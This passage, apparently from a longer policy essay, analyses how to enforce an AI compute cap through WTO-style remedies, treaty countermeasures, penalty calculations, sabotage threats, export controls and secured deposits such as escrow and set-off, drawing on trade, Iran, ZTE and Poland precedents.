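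Some scholars argue that the World Trade Organization (WTO) uses a liability rule. A member that loses a case gets a reasonable time to change its law. If it doesn't, the two governments negotiate compensation, and if that fails, the winner may withdraw trade concessions worth as much as the continuing harm. The loser owes nothing for harm it caused before the deadline. In a dispute over the European Union's banana tariffs, the United States argued that its sanctions were an incentive to comply and so didn't need to match its losses precisely. The arbitrators agreed that sanctions were meant to encourage compliance but did not allow punitive ones. A government willing to bear sanctions equal to the harm can therefore keep breaking the rule.

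Schwartz and Sykes think governments wanted this result. Nobody can foresee every case where a promise will become politically impossible to keep, and they suggest that the European ban on hormone-treated beef may have been one. If a government needed permission from every affected WTO member (the WTO had 144 members at the time), any of them could hold out for a larger share of the gain. In *Efficient Breach of International Law*, Posner and Sykes extend the argument beyond trade and maintain that some violations of international law are economically desirable.

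Jackson (2004), in *International Law Status of WTO Dispute Settlement Reports*, replies that the loser has a legal duty to comply. Under the WTO's rules, compensation and retaliation are temporary, full compliance is preferred to either, and a case stays on the agenda until the members resolve it. The rules also do not require a government to withdraw a measure that harms another member without breaking a rule, which implies that it must withdraw a measure that breaks one. Schwartz and Sykes had already answered part of this argument, writing that "preferred" is a weak word and that members who wanted compliance in every case would have set a harsher sanction.

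Jackson's policy arguments are more useful for a compute cap. He argues that the people who settle an ordinary contract dispute are usually those with something at stake, but when governments settle a trade dispute, the millions of traders who rely on the rules have no say. He also objects that a right to buy out of an obligation favours rich countries. He concedes that governments may need some leeway, provided it doesn't undermine the rules.

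People outside a compute agreement have even less say than traders do, and they stand to lose much more than an export market. The case for a buy-out is also weaker on its own terms. Schwartz and Sykes accept that a property rule is likely to be better when bargaining is easy or when departing from the promise is always inefficient. Two laboratories can renegotiate a cap without having to bargain with 142 other parties, and they can raise it for both if safety methods improve. *Breach, Remedies and Dispute Settlement in Trade Agreements* also makes the choice of rule depend on the economic and contracting environment, so the WTO's answer can't be copied unchanged. With fifty member states, hold-outs would again be a problem, but a vote to amend the cap could deal with them without letting each member buy its own exemption.

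The WTO's penalty-free period would be especially dangerous. If A could keep using a forbidden cluster for a "reasonable time" after losing a case, it might finish its training run before it owed anything.

### How far the law lets a state retaliate

A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act that an injured state may take to make a wrongdoing state comply. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the injured state must first call on the wrongdoer to comply, and should normally announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. It may not use or threaten force. It should choose reversible steps and must stop once the other side complies, because the purpose is to restore compliance, not to punish.

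Countermeasures must also be proportionate to the injury, taking account of how serious the breach is and which rights it affects. In 1978 France refused to let Pan Am passengers change to a smaller aircraft in London on the way to Paris, and in response the United States prepared to bar some Air France flights to Los Angeles. An arbitral tribunal did not find the American plan clearly disproportionate, even though the flights were not of equal value, because the dispute also involved a wider principle of air transport policy. In a later dispute, Hungary abandoned its part of a dam project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water.

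A countermeasure may affect only the wrongdoer's rights. If State A exceeds the cap by 2e26 FLOP in a treaty with fifty members, an overrun of the same size by State B might look proportionate, but it would also breach State B's obligations to the other members. State B also could not take countermeasures if State A had stopped its breach and a tribunal able to make binding orders was considering the case. A clause that allows both payment and retaliation therefore needs to list the permitted responses, so that states do not have to justify them under the general rules on countermeasures.

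A state can respond to a more serious breach by suspending the treaty. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies to a material breach, meaning an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. A late declaration would rarely qualify, but a secret run above the cap would. In a two-party treaty, the injured state may suspend or end the treaty, in whole or in part. In a larger treaty, the other parties can do so by unanimous agreement. Any of them may also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every member's position, as cheating on disarmament might.

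The Convention normally requires a state to give three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency. A lead of four to eight months could be half gone by then, but a treaty can set a shorter period. The United States has never ratified the Convention, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law.

Suspending a treaty may not remedy the breach that prompted the suspension, as the end of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows. The United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty in 2014. In February 2019 it suspended its own obligations, citing a material breach, and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia then suspended the treaty too, and the treaty ended that August. The United States was free to build the missiles it had given up, but Russia still had the missiles that the United States had complained about.

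### Music, cotton and lumber

Cash payments are rare in trade disputes. In three cases where a government offered or paid money, it had a different effect each time.

American law lets many bars, restaurants and shops play broadcast music without paying royalties. In 2000 a WTO panel found that this broke US copyright obligations, and in November 2001 arbitrators put the EU's loss at about €1.2m a year. In January 2002 the EU asked for permission to retaliate. According to *Section 110(5) of US Copyright Act*, from the Office of the United States Trade Representative, the two sides notified a temporary arrangement on 23 June 2003. The United States paid a lump sum of $3.3m into a fund for activities that benefit music copyright holders, such as awareness campaigns. An American status report, *United States - Section 110(5) of the US Copyright Act*, records that the arrangement covered the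 period to 20 December 2004.

Congress still hasn't changed the law. By July 2026 the United States had reached the 247th addendum to its status report, and the EU replied that it would like to resolve the case as soon as possible, according to *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS. The payment paused the dispute for about three years but did not lead to compliance. With so little money at stake, neither side has had much reason to press harder.

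In the cotton case, the United States paid after Brazil made a serious threat to retaliate. Brazil had shown that American subsidies to cotton growers broke WTO rules, and the United States had not removed them. On 31 August 2009 arbitrators allowed Brazil to retaliate by $147.3m a year, plus a variable sum for export credit guarantees. Brazil calculated that the total for 2010 was about $829m. It prepared tariffs on American goods worth about $591m of that and intended to retaliate for the rest in areas such as patents and copyright. These plans alarmed American industries unconnected to cotton.

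In April 2010, just before the tariffs were due to start, the United States made an interim deal with Brazil to pay $147.3m a year for technical assistance to Brazilian cotton farmers. It kept subsidising its own growers while it paid. The payments stopped in the autumn of 2013, and Brazil began preparing to retaliate again. On 1 October 2014 the United States agreed to pay a final $300m and change its export credit guarantees, and Brazil agreed to end the case. The parties had improvised something close to a payment-first arrangement. Brazil received money for as long as its threat was credible and the United States preferred paying to changing its law.

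Threats of this kind now depend on a WTO dispute system that only partly works. Arbitrators still authorise retaliation. *WTO: EU gains right to retaliate* (Kanth, 2025) reports that in October 2025 they allowed the EU to retaliate by $13.64m a year over American duties on Spanish olives. But the WTO's appeals court has no members, because the United States keeps blocking appointments. It did so for the 95th time on 24 February 2026, and it also appealed to that court against a ruling on its tax credits, according to *WTO: In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026). A losing party can delay a case indefinitely by appealing to a court with no members. If a compute treaty allows retaliation only after a final ruling, it has to prevent an accused party from blocking that ruling.

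The lumber dispute tested whether a payment can cure a breach. Under the Softwood Lumber Agreement of 2006, Canada restricted its lumber exports to the United States. In March 2008 a tribunal in London found that Canada had miscalculated its quotas for the first six months of 2007, so that four provinces had shipped too much. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Softwood Lumber Arbitration and Retrospective Trade Remedies*, the parties then disagreed about whether Canada only had to calculate correctly from July 2007 or also had to make up for the earlier excess.

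On 26 February 2009 the tribunal gave Canada 30 days to cure the breach. If it failed, Canada had to collect an extra 10% charge on exports from the four provinces until it had collected C$68.26m, then worth US$54.8m. On 27 March, the day before the deadline, Canada offered the United States US$36.66m instead. The United States refused the money and in April imposed its own 10% duties. USTR maintained that the agreement allowed them.

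Canada asked the tribunal to rule that its offer had cured the breach, but the tribunal refused that September. It held that no payment between the two governments could cure the breach, because such a payment would not affect lumber exports, according to USTR's *Tribunal Finds Canada Failed to Cure Breach of the Softwood Lumber Agreement* (2009). In a Government of Canada statement (2009), trade minister Stockwell Day still called the offer fair but said his government would comply.

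Canada's own charge began on 1 September 2010, and the United States then lifted its duties on new shipments. USTR's *Notice and Modification of Action* (2010) explains that money collected through both the duties and the charge would count towards the total. Canada expected to reach that total in June 2011, four years after the breach. It was collecting about C$3m a month from exporters and passing the money to the four provincial governments, according to Canada Gazette's *Expiry of the Application of Section 12.1 of the Softwood Lumber Products* (2011). At that rate, roughly C$30m of the penalty stayed in Canada. The United States could accept this because it objected to there being too much Canadian lumber, and the charge made that lumber more expensive regardless of who kept the money.

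A compute cap also limits a quantity, so an arbitrator could likewise hold that a payment from A to B does nothing about the excess computing. Compute payback is a closer equivalent of the Canadian charge. The tribunal took about six months to decide whether an offer of money was enough. The drafters of a cap can avoid that argument by listing what A must do to cure a breach.

### The $7bn ceiling

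Brazil's position raises the question of how much a violator will pay to avoid retaliation. In the example, ending the agreement costs each laboratory $3bn a year. Suppose each year of delay multiplies the present value of money by 0.7. The first loss, a year from now, is then worth $2.1bn today, the second is worth $1.47bn, and all the losses together are worth $7bn (3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.3).

If no court can make A pay, and B's only threat is to end the agreement, A will pay at most $7bn to preserve it. The penalties that deter A, $7.9bn with the first check alone and $9.4bn with both, are both higher than that. So A could break the cap, refuse to pay if the verifier proved the breach, and let the agreement end.

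Setting the penalty at exactly $7bn doesn't quite deter a breach either. At a 40% proof rate, A expects to pay $2.8bn for a breach that gains it $3bn. A compliant laboratory also expects to lose $140m to false alarms, so breaking the cap is better by about $340m a year. Better inspections could close this gap. A $7bn penalty would deter if the first check caught 45% of breaches instead of 40%, with the same false-alarm rate.

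The weight of 0.7 is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. The weight accounts for both ordinary interest and the chance that the agreement collapses for some other reason. With interest at 10%, a weight of 0.7 means A gives the agreement about a 77% chance of surviving each year.

| Weight of next year's money | Most A would pay | Proof rate at which that sum deters A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $3bn | No proof rate is high enough |
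| 0.6 | $4.5bn | 69% |
| 0.7 | $7bn | 45% |
| 0.8 | $12bn | 27% |
| 0.9 | $27bn | 13% |

An agreement that the parties expect to last can therefore support a larger penalty and work with weaker inspections than one they renew every year amid talk of abandoning it.

Adding retaliation to the payment doesn't raise the maximum total penalty. If B ends the agreement whether or not A pays, A has no reason to pay. If B suspends it for one year, A loses $2.1bn and will pay no more than another $4.9bn, so the total is still at most $7bn. To raise that limit, B has to threaten A with more than the loss of the agreement.

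Ending the agreement would cost B $7bn too, which weakens B's threat. Suppose A admits a breach, refuses to pay the agreed penalty and offers $1bn instead. If B accepts, it gets $1bn and keeps the agreement, whereas carrying out its threat would leave it with neither. Economists often assume that two equally strong bargainers split the gain from a deal evenly. Here each side gains $7bn from keeping the agreement before any payment, so an even split requires A to pay nothing.

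B does have reasons to insist on payment. If it settles for nothing, A will probably cheat again, and others who hear about the settlement may cheat too. The drafters can also take the decision away from B by having the agreement suspend automatically if the penalty is still unpaid after 60 days. Even then, the two laboratories could sign a new agreement the next day. The drafters could make renegotiation harder by giving a third party, such as the fund that receives most of the money, its own right to payment, so that B alone couldn't forgive the debt.

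A threat of limited retaliation is more credible. Suppose the clause lets B exceed its cap by 2e26 FLOP in the following year while A stays within its own. In the example, B would gain $3bn and A would lose $2bn, so B would be willing to carry out the threat. This kind of retaliation is the nearest equivalent of withdrawing trade concessions. But a retaliatory tariff mostly costs money, while this response would add a second oversized run to the first and expose outsiders to the risk again. It also costs A only $1.4bn in today's money, less than half of what A gained.

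### When the violator no longer needs the agreement

The calculation depends on A wanting B's cooperation next year. In trade that is nearly always true. The United States was going to need Brazil as a market however the cotton dispute ended. A laboratory that expects a forbidden training run to put it permanently ahead might not want future cooperation.

Suppose A believes the run has a one-in-four chance of giving it a decisive lead. If A gains that lead, it will have no use for the agreement and will pay nothing voluntarily. Otherwise it will still pay up to $7bn. The most A can expect to pay after a proved breach therefore falls to $5.25bn, so the verifier would have to prove 59% of breaches to deter it. This calculation leaves out the value of the lead, which would make A's gain much larger than $3bn.

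There are reasons to doubt that a single run would have this effect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by less than a year, and rivals copy one another's methods quickly. A leading laboratory would still depend on chip makers, electricity suppliers, customers and its host government. But the penalty would fail if A merely believed that the run would have this effect, and fear of falling behind could also make it fail. Axios quotes Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, warning that this fear could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

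If A believes that, B needs a response that works whether or not A values the agreement. B might stop the run before it finishes, or control something that A will need even if A wins.

### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes the most drastic version of the first response. It predicts that if one state aggressively pursues sole dominance in AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds, using methods that range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It argues that this already describes the leading AI powers' position, because such projects are relatively easy to disrupt.

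The threat avoids the ceiling because it doesn't depend on A wanting to keep cooperating. A state that expected to lose its data centre before the model was ready would have less to gain from starting. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists poisoning models and attacking chip supply chains as further possible steps, and says the threat alone might lead countries to police themselves. It says a state might act because it feared that a rival would gain a strategic advantage or lose control of its system.

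Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. In 2025 Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, questioned whether sabotage could reliably stop a programme and warned of escalation between great powers. Wildeford and Delaney argued the same year that states can't see a rival's progress clearly enough and have no agreed threshold for acting. Past sabotage has mostly delayed programmes. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran replaced them within months.

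A compute treaty would answer part of the criticism by setting a numerical limit. State B could announce in advance that it would act against any run above 1e27 FLOP, instead of judging for itself when a rival was bidding for dominance. International law would still limit how State B could act. Preventive sabotage can't be a countermeasure, because nobody has yet committed a breach. After a breach, a reversible cyber operation that stopped the run might be a lawful countermeasure, but a missile strike would not be. The protective actions in the MIRI draft rest on self-defence for this reason.

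False findings make the threat of retaliation much more dangerous than a fine. With the invented figures from earlier, only 51% of single alarms point to a real breach, so a state that acted on the first alarm would retaliate against a compliant country almost half the time. Two states that both comply for ten years would face a 33% chance of at least one false alarm between them. Requiring two independent checks to agree would cut that chance to 2%. But the second check takes time, and a state that thinks a rival's training run is almost finished may not wait.

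A tribunal can order a mistaken fine to be refunded with interest, but it can't undo a war started by a mistaken strike. The innocent state would see an unprovoked attack and might strike back, and each side would then believe that the other had broken the agreement. Under the International Law Commission's rules, a state that takes countermeasures over a breach that never happened is responsible for acting unlawfully, whatever it believed at the time, but that liability would be of little use if both sides had already lost their data centres.

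An agreed penalty can make this less likely because State B can first demand payment and a pause while the second check runs. State B can then treat a refusal to pause as more serious than the original alarm. A pause that State B can verify also lowers the pressure to strike early.

### Cutting off chips

Restricting chip exports is slower than sabotage, but much less dangerous and easier to justify. A government that stops selling something it never promised to sell needs no earlier breach to excuse it, so the limits on countermeasures don't apply unless the restriction breaks a trade agreement. China complained at the WTO in December 2022 that American chip controls broke such an agreement, and the United States replied that the controls concern national security.

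Access to chips would also increase the penalty A is willing to pay in the example. Suppose B's government supplies A with chips worth an extra $1bn a year to A, on condition that A complies with the cap and pays any penalty it owes. Refusing to pay would then cost A $4bn a year instead of $3bn, and the most it would pay would rise from $7bn to about $9.3bn, which is enough for the $7.9bn penalty but just short of the $9.4bn one.

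A chip cutoff would limit a country's computing power fairly quickly. If chip sales grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, the rate Epoch AI gives, a country that imports all its chips would have about 20% less computing power after three months than it would otherwise have had, and about 60% less after a year. A cutoff couldn't stop a training run already under way, because the country would keep the chips it owned.

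American leverage over China is harder to judge because the United States has already restricted so much. The most advanced chip China may buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of them while it tried to build its own, according to The Straits Times. He also thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. If he is right, better American chips would be valuable to China. But its small orders suggest that it would rather wait than depend on a supplier that can cut it off, and each use of that threat strengthens this preference.

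Export controls can snap back after a breach only if the United States has first relaxed them, which many officials would see as arming a rival. A verified cap would weaken this objection, because China could use the extra chips only within its limit. But if China later left the agreement, it would have more computing power than it has now.

Two American laboratories would have no such leverage over each other. If they asked Nvidia to stop supplying whichever one broke the cap, the arrangement could look like a group boycott and add to their antitrust problem. A government could make compliance a condition of a data-centre permit, but officials would then decide whether to enforce it, and they might have their own reasons to keep a leading laboratory running.

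## Securing the payment in advance

Two American laboratories can't cut off each other's supply of chips, but each can hand over money before the agreement starts. A laboratory that breaches the agreement then can't choose whether to pay, because someone else already has the money.

Without that security, A may be unable to pay. A laboratory that spent its last funds on a forbidden run has little left, and B must share it with the other creditors. In an American liquidation, any part of a penalty that doesn't compensate an actual loss ranks behind ordinary debts, and that includes most of the $7.9bn penalty. A may also have enough assets to pay but keep them where no court will seize them, as governments can by relying on state immunity. Or it may refuse to pay, or leave the agreement before anyone can collect.

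### Ways to secure a penalty

| Security | Who holds the asset | What releases it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | A bank or another third party | A finding of breach sends it to the payee; otherwise A gets it back at the end | A doesn't refill it after a payout, or a government freezes it |
| Bank guarantee | A keeps its money, and a bank owes the sum | A document named in the guarantee, such as the verifier's certificate | It expires, or someone obtains payment on a false claim |
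| Performance bond | A keeps its money, and an insurer owes the sum | Proof that A defaulted | The insurer disputes the default |
| Suspended fine | A | The enforcer ends the suspension | A has spent the money, or the enforcer backs down |
| Set-off | Whoever owes A money | A leaves the penalty unpaid, and the holder deducts it | The holder owes A too little |
| Pledged compute | A data-centre operator | A finding of breach lets the operator switch off or sell the chips | The chips lose value, or A buys others |

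A bank guarantee payable on demand would suit a compute agreement fairly well. The bank pays when it receives the right document, without deciding who is right, and courts rarely stop the payment unless there is clear fraud. But the bank will charge a fee, and if it doubts that A could reimburse $7.9bn it will also want collateral, which would make a guarantee hardest to get for the laboratories that most need one.

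An American performance bond is slower, because the insurer normally investigates before it pays. If a builder defaults, the insurer can hire another builder to finish the job. Nobody else can keep a compute cap on A's behalf, so the insurer could only pay money.

Pledged chips can secure only part of the penalty. At the MIRI draft's price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, $7.9bn buys roughly 250,000 H100s, but A needs only about 80,000, worth $2.5bn, to use its whole allowance at 40% efficiency. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, those 80,000 chips will be worth about $1.7bn a year later, so the operator has to revalue them regularly. It also shouldn't hand them to B, which would then have more computing power than it needs to reach its own cap.

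### The account Iran stopped refilling

The United States and Iran set up a deposit in January 1981, in the Algiers Declarations that ended the hostage crisis at the American embassy in Tehran. The two governments sent American companies' and citizens' claims against Iran to the new Iran-United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague. Of the Iranian money that the United States had frozen, $1bn went into a Security Account at a Dutch bank. The Tribunal describes the account's sole purpose as securing and paying claims against Iran. Once the Tribunal had made an award, Algeria's central bank, as escrow agent, instructed the Dutch bank to pay. American claimants collected more than $2bn in this way, without having to search for Iranian property.

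Whenever the balance fell below $500m, Iran had to bring it back up to that level, and it could use the interest the money had earned to do so. In November 1992 Iran stopped refilling the account. The United States brought a case asking the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal to order Iran to restore the $500m, and to let claimants collect their awards some other way whenever Iran failed to restore it. At the hearing in 1999, Iran replied that only two claims by American nationals were left and that the account already held enough for them. The United States pointed to a counterclaim of its own with a face value well above $500m.

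In December 2000 the Tribunal held that Iran had broken its obligation and said that it expected Iran to comply in future. Richard Mosk, one of the American judges, thought this statement was sufficient (Mosk 2000, *Concurring Opinion of Richard M. Mosk*). The United States later brought a second case over the same obligation. According to Assadollah Noori's separate opinion, the main question in that case was whether the first ruling had been final and binding.

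The original $1bn was easy to secure because the United States already controlled Iranian assets and could make their release depend on the deal. Refilling the account needed Iran's cooperation, so that part of the arrangement was an unsecured promise. A compute agreement would have the same problem after the first finding against A. A could deposit two penalties' worth at the start, but that doubles the cost. It would be cheaper to make each year's compute allowance depend on a full deposit, and to let B suspend its own obligations if A hasn't refilled the account within, say, 30 days.

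### ZTE's escrow and its suspended ban

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, settled an American export-control case in March 2017. It paid $892m, and the US government suspended another $300m of the fine and a ban on buying American technology, provided ZTE complied with the settlement. ZTE kept the $300m during the suspension.

ZTE also promised to discipline the employees involved but paid them bonuses instead, according to Thompson Hine's *Department of Commerce Announces Sanctions Deal with China's ZTE* (2018). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the ban into effect on 15 April 2018, according to Crowell & Moring's *ZTE Back in Business as Commerce Department Lifts Denial Order* (2018). By early May ZTE had stopped its main operations. On 13 May President Trump announced that he was working with Xi Jinping to get the company back into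 business, against the advice of American law enforcement and intelligence officials.

The new settlement, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *ZTE Corporation and ZTE Kangxun Settlement Agreement*, required ZTE to pay $1bn within 60 days. Within 90 days it also had to place $400m in escrow at an American bank, which ZTE chose and BIS approved. ZTE gets the $400m back after a ten-year probation if it complies. If it doesn't, BIS may immediately take all or part of the money at its discretion, and may also revive the ban, which BIS had suspended again. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018) describes the escrow and the suspended ban as interlocking with a compliance team that BIS selects and ZTE pays for.

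The ban was a suspended penalty severe enough to close the company, and the government lifted it within three months. Taking $400m from an escrow account puts nobody out of work, so a future administration would find it easier to go through with. That is a good reason for a compute agreement to put a moderate, automatic charge before any drastic sanction. The rest of the design is harder to copy. BIS decides whether ZTE has broken the terms and how much of the money to take, which ZTE accepted because its business was at a standstill. Two laboratories negotiating as equals would each want a third party to make those decisions.

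### Deducting Poland's fines

The EU used set-off to collect a penalty from Poland. In 2021 the Court of Justice ordered Poland to stop mining lignite at Turów, near the Czech border, while it considered a Czech complaint. Poland kept mining, and the Court imposed a penalty of €500,000 a day. When the government refused to pay, the European Commission deducted the money in five instalments from EU funds due to Poland, according to TVN24's *CJEU says EU lawfully deducted Poland's fines for Turow mine*. The total came to €68.5m for the 137 days up to 3 February 2022, when Poland and the Czech Republic settled.

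Poland argued that the settlement had cancelled the debt. The EU's General Court disagreed (Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court maintains Poland's obligation to pay the daily penalty*, 2024), and the higher court dismissed Poland's appeal on 22 January 2026 (Agence Europe's *Turów mine*). The Czech government could end its own complaint, but it couldn't forgive a debt Poland owed to the EU.

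The Commission used the same method for the much larger penalty over Poland's disciplinary body for judges. It first asked for payment and warned that it would otherwise deduct the money, as the General Court of the European Union's *Republic of Poland v European Commission* (2025) records. In six of the decisions that followed, it deducted about €320.2m, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Poland sued to get that money back and lost in February 2025.

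Most creditors have to go to court to collect, and the debtor keeps the money until they win. With set-off, the Commission had the money throughout, and Poland had to sue. The method works because Poland receives large agricultural and cohesion funds from the EU. Two rival laboratories seldom owe each other anything, but a cloud company that holds a large prepayment from A could deduct an agreed penalty from it. This would secure the penalty only up to the unused balance, which A could run down before cheating.

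### What deposit experiments leave out

Economists have mostly studied deposits for public goods, such as clean air, which people enjoy whether or not they help pay for them. *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2007) sets out the basic scheme in theory, without an experiment. Each player first decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral institution. If everyone pays, the institution refunds only those who go on to contribute their agreed share. If anyone refuses, the institution refunds every deposit, and players may contribute as little as they like.

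Suppose four players have 20 tokens each, and every token that someone contributes gives half a token to each of the four. The contributor then loses half a token for each token contributed, so a selfish player contributes nothing. To make a player contribute ten tokens, the deposit has to be more than five. If all four comply, they finish with 30 tokens each instead of 20.

The same 20 tokens have to cover both the contribution and the deposit, so the scheme can't demand more than about 13 tokens from anyone. To get round this limit, Gerber and Wichardt suggest that the players take smaller steps and the institution return the deposit after each step for reuse. A monthly compute cap might reduce the deposit for the same reason. But if the verifier needs six months to prove a breach, the deposit must cover at least six months of possible overruns. The holder should also keep the money for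 that long after a party leaves, or A could finish a secret run, withdraw and collect its refund.

Cherry and McEvoy tested deposits in an experiment reported in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (2013). Players chose whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit, then decided how much to contribute. When the agreement needed everyone to join, groups achieved nearly all the available gains. When it needed only some players, deposits worked far less well and sometimes made matters worse. A compute agreement should therefore probably not start until every named laboratory has paid its deposit. That condition is modest for two laboratories, but with ten, any one could block the agreement by withholding its deposit.

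Deposits also remained effective in an experiment in which players were uncertain how much the public good would benefit them. Charging people after they break a pledge has a poorer record. *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) describes an experiment in which groups voted on the emissions targets that members pledged, and some versions fined members who missed them. The agreements did not reduce emissions. Players who help set their own targets may avoid the fine by pledging little, and a deposit wouldn't prevent that.

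The main thing missing from the basic experimental design is verification error. The experimenters know exactly what each player contributed, so a deposit slightly larger than the gain from cheating is enough to deter it. For A, that would be just over $3bn instead of $7.9bn. McEvoy (2013), *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, considers imperfect monitoring, but in a theoretical model rather than an experiment. The experiments also provide a deposit holder that nobody suspects of favouring a rival, and their stakes are tiny compared with a lead in AI.

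Gerber and Wichardt see a further advantage in deposits. Because the players want their money back, the institution can require them to prove that they contributed. This doesn't carry over well to AI agreements, because a power company can prove that it installed a filter, but a laboratory can't prove that it has no hidden data centre. If the refund depended on such proof, an honest laboratory might never get its deposit back.

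*Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) presents the most recent and most optimistic theory. In its model, players of a repeated game pay deposits in instalments, which can sustain cooperation even when everyone knows which round is the last. In many standard versions of the prisoner's dilemma, two or three rounds are enough for the scheme to work. The model assumes that everyone sees what everyone else did, and Salizzoni and colleagues name noisy monitoring as the first thing to study next. They suggest using the mechanism for climate and trade agreements, and for AI agents that bargain with one another, with a smart contract (a program that releases funds under preset conditions) holding the money. The mechanism would be harder to apply to a pact between the companies that build those agents, because no program can observe a hidden data centre.

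### What the deposit costs

A compliant laboratory gets its deposit back, so it loses only the use of the money in the meantime. If A pays 8% a year to raise funds and the deposit earns 4%, the net cost is 4%, or $316m a year on $7.9bn. That is about a tenth of the $3bn a year that the agreement is worth to A compared with a race. A start-up whose investors expect much higher returns might face a net cost of 12%, or nearly $950m a year.

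A may not need to deposit the full sum. If A believes that B will end the agreement over an unpaid penalty, A will pay up to $7bn to prevent that. A then needs to secure only the remaining $0.9bn, at a cost of about $36m a year.

That figure is a minimum. False alarms cost a compliant A about $158m a year if the money goes to a third party, and the deposit also costs money, so the agreement is worth a little less to A than the $7bn figure implies. Allowing for both, the deposit should be nearer $1.4bn, which costs about $56m a year.

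If B's threat is empty, A has to deposit the whole $7.9bn. If A thinks there is an even chance that B will carry out the threat, the threat is worth $3.5bn and the deposit must cover the other $4.4bn, which costs $176m a year. The full deposit is also safer if A hopes that one forbidden run will put it permanently ahead. A would still lose the deposit, although it may value the lead at far more than $7.9bn.

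Better verification reduces these costs even though it requires a larger penalty.

| | First check alone | Both checks must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | $7.9bn | $9.4bn |
| Yearly cost of depositing all of it | $316m | $376m |
| Yearly cost of depositing only the part above $7bn | $36m | $96m |
| Yearly cost of false alarms to a compliant laboratory | $158m | $9m |

The second check adds $60m a year to the cost of the deposit but reduces the expected cost of false alarms by $149m. Both laboratories should want it if running it costs each of them less than about $89m a year.

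A fixed end date raises the required deposit. In the final year A has no future cooperation to lose, so the threat to end the agreement is worthless and A has to deposit the full $7.9bn. A year earlier, the threat is worth $2.1bn, so a deposit of $5.8bn is enough. Salizzoni and colleagues find that collecting deposits as late as the incentives allow is cheapest, since idle money is costly, but they recommend collecting earlier where the main danger is that someone will leave. Collecting earlier seems better for a compute agreement, because a deposit due in the fifth year does nothing to stop a laboratory from leaving in the second.

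### Who holds the money and who receives it

Two American laboratories could use almost any large bank, but governments would have more trouble agreeing on a holder. Western countries froze roughly $300bn of Russia's central bank reserves after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and Chinese negotiators would ask what would prevent the same from happening to their deposit. A third country would have to hold the deposits and promise both sides not to freeze them for unrelated reasons. Salizzoni and colleagues suggest that governments could pledge sovereign bonds. But a government's own bonds are only its promise to pay, and the deposit is meant to avoid relying on that promise. State A would have to pledge gold or a third country's bonds, because State B could refuse to honour bonds it had issued itself.

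The parties also have to decide who gets the money after a breach. Paying B compensates it, but also rewards it for a false accusation. Suppose B could raise the false-alarm rate from 2% to 5% by making an accusation over every odd meter reading. If B received the whole $7.9bn, the extra false alarms would be worth about $237m a year to it. They would be worth $60m if B received only $2bn, and nothing if all the money went to a neutral fund.

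If a fund were the only payee, though, B would have little reason to spend money on finding breaches. A could also offer B $1bn to drop a sound complaint, and both would be better off. The proof rate might then fall well below 40%.

It seems best to pay B its $2bn loss and send the other $5.9bn to the fund. B will still recover less than it loses on average, because the verifier proves only two breaches in five and B gets nothing for the rest. Paying B $5bn after each finding would correct that, but B would then gain $3bn from every correct finding and $5bn from every false one. Once B has filed a complaint, it shouldn't be able to withdraw it or forgive the fund's share, just as the Czech government couldn't forgive what Poland owed the EU.

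The fund should be independent of both the verifier and the deposit holder. Salizzoni and colleagues allow the holder to keep forfeited money, which could pay for its services. This is harmless in a model where everyone can see who cheated, but when findings can be wrong, nobody who influences them should profit from them. The fund also should not make grants to AI developers, because B could then recover through a grant what the clause had denied it. It could pay for work that benefits the people who bore the risk of the forbidden run, such as defending hospitals and power grids against AI-assisted attacks.

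The holder should keep all the money until A's time to appeal has run out. If A wins, it gets its deposit back with interest. B should then pay A's costs if B knew the accusation was false, but not if B made an honest mistake, because the risk of having to pay would make B hesitate to report a real breach.
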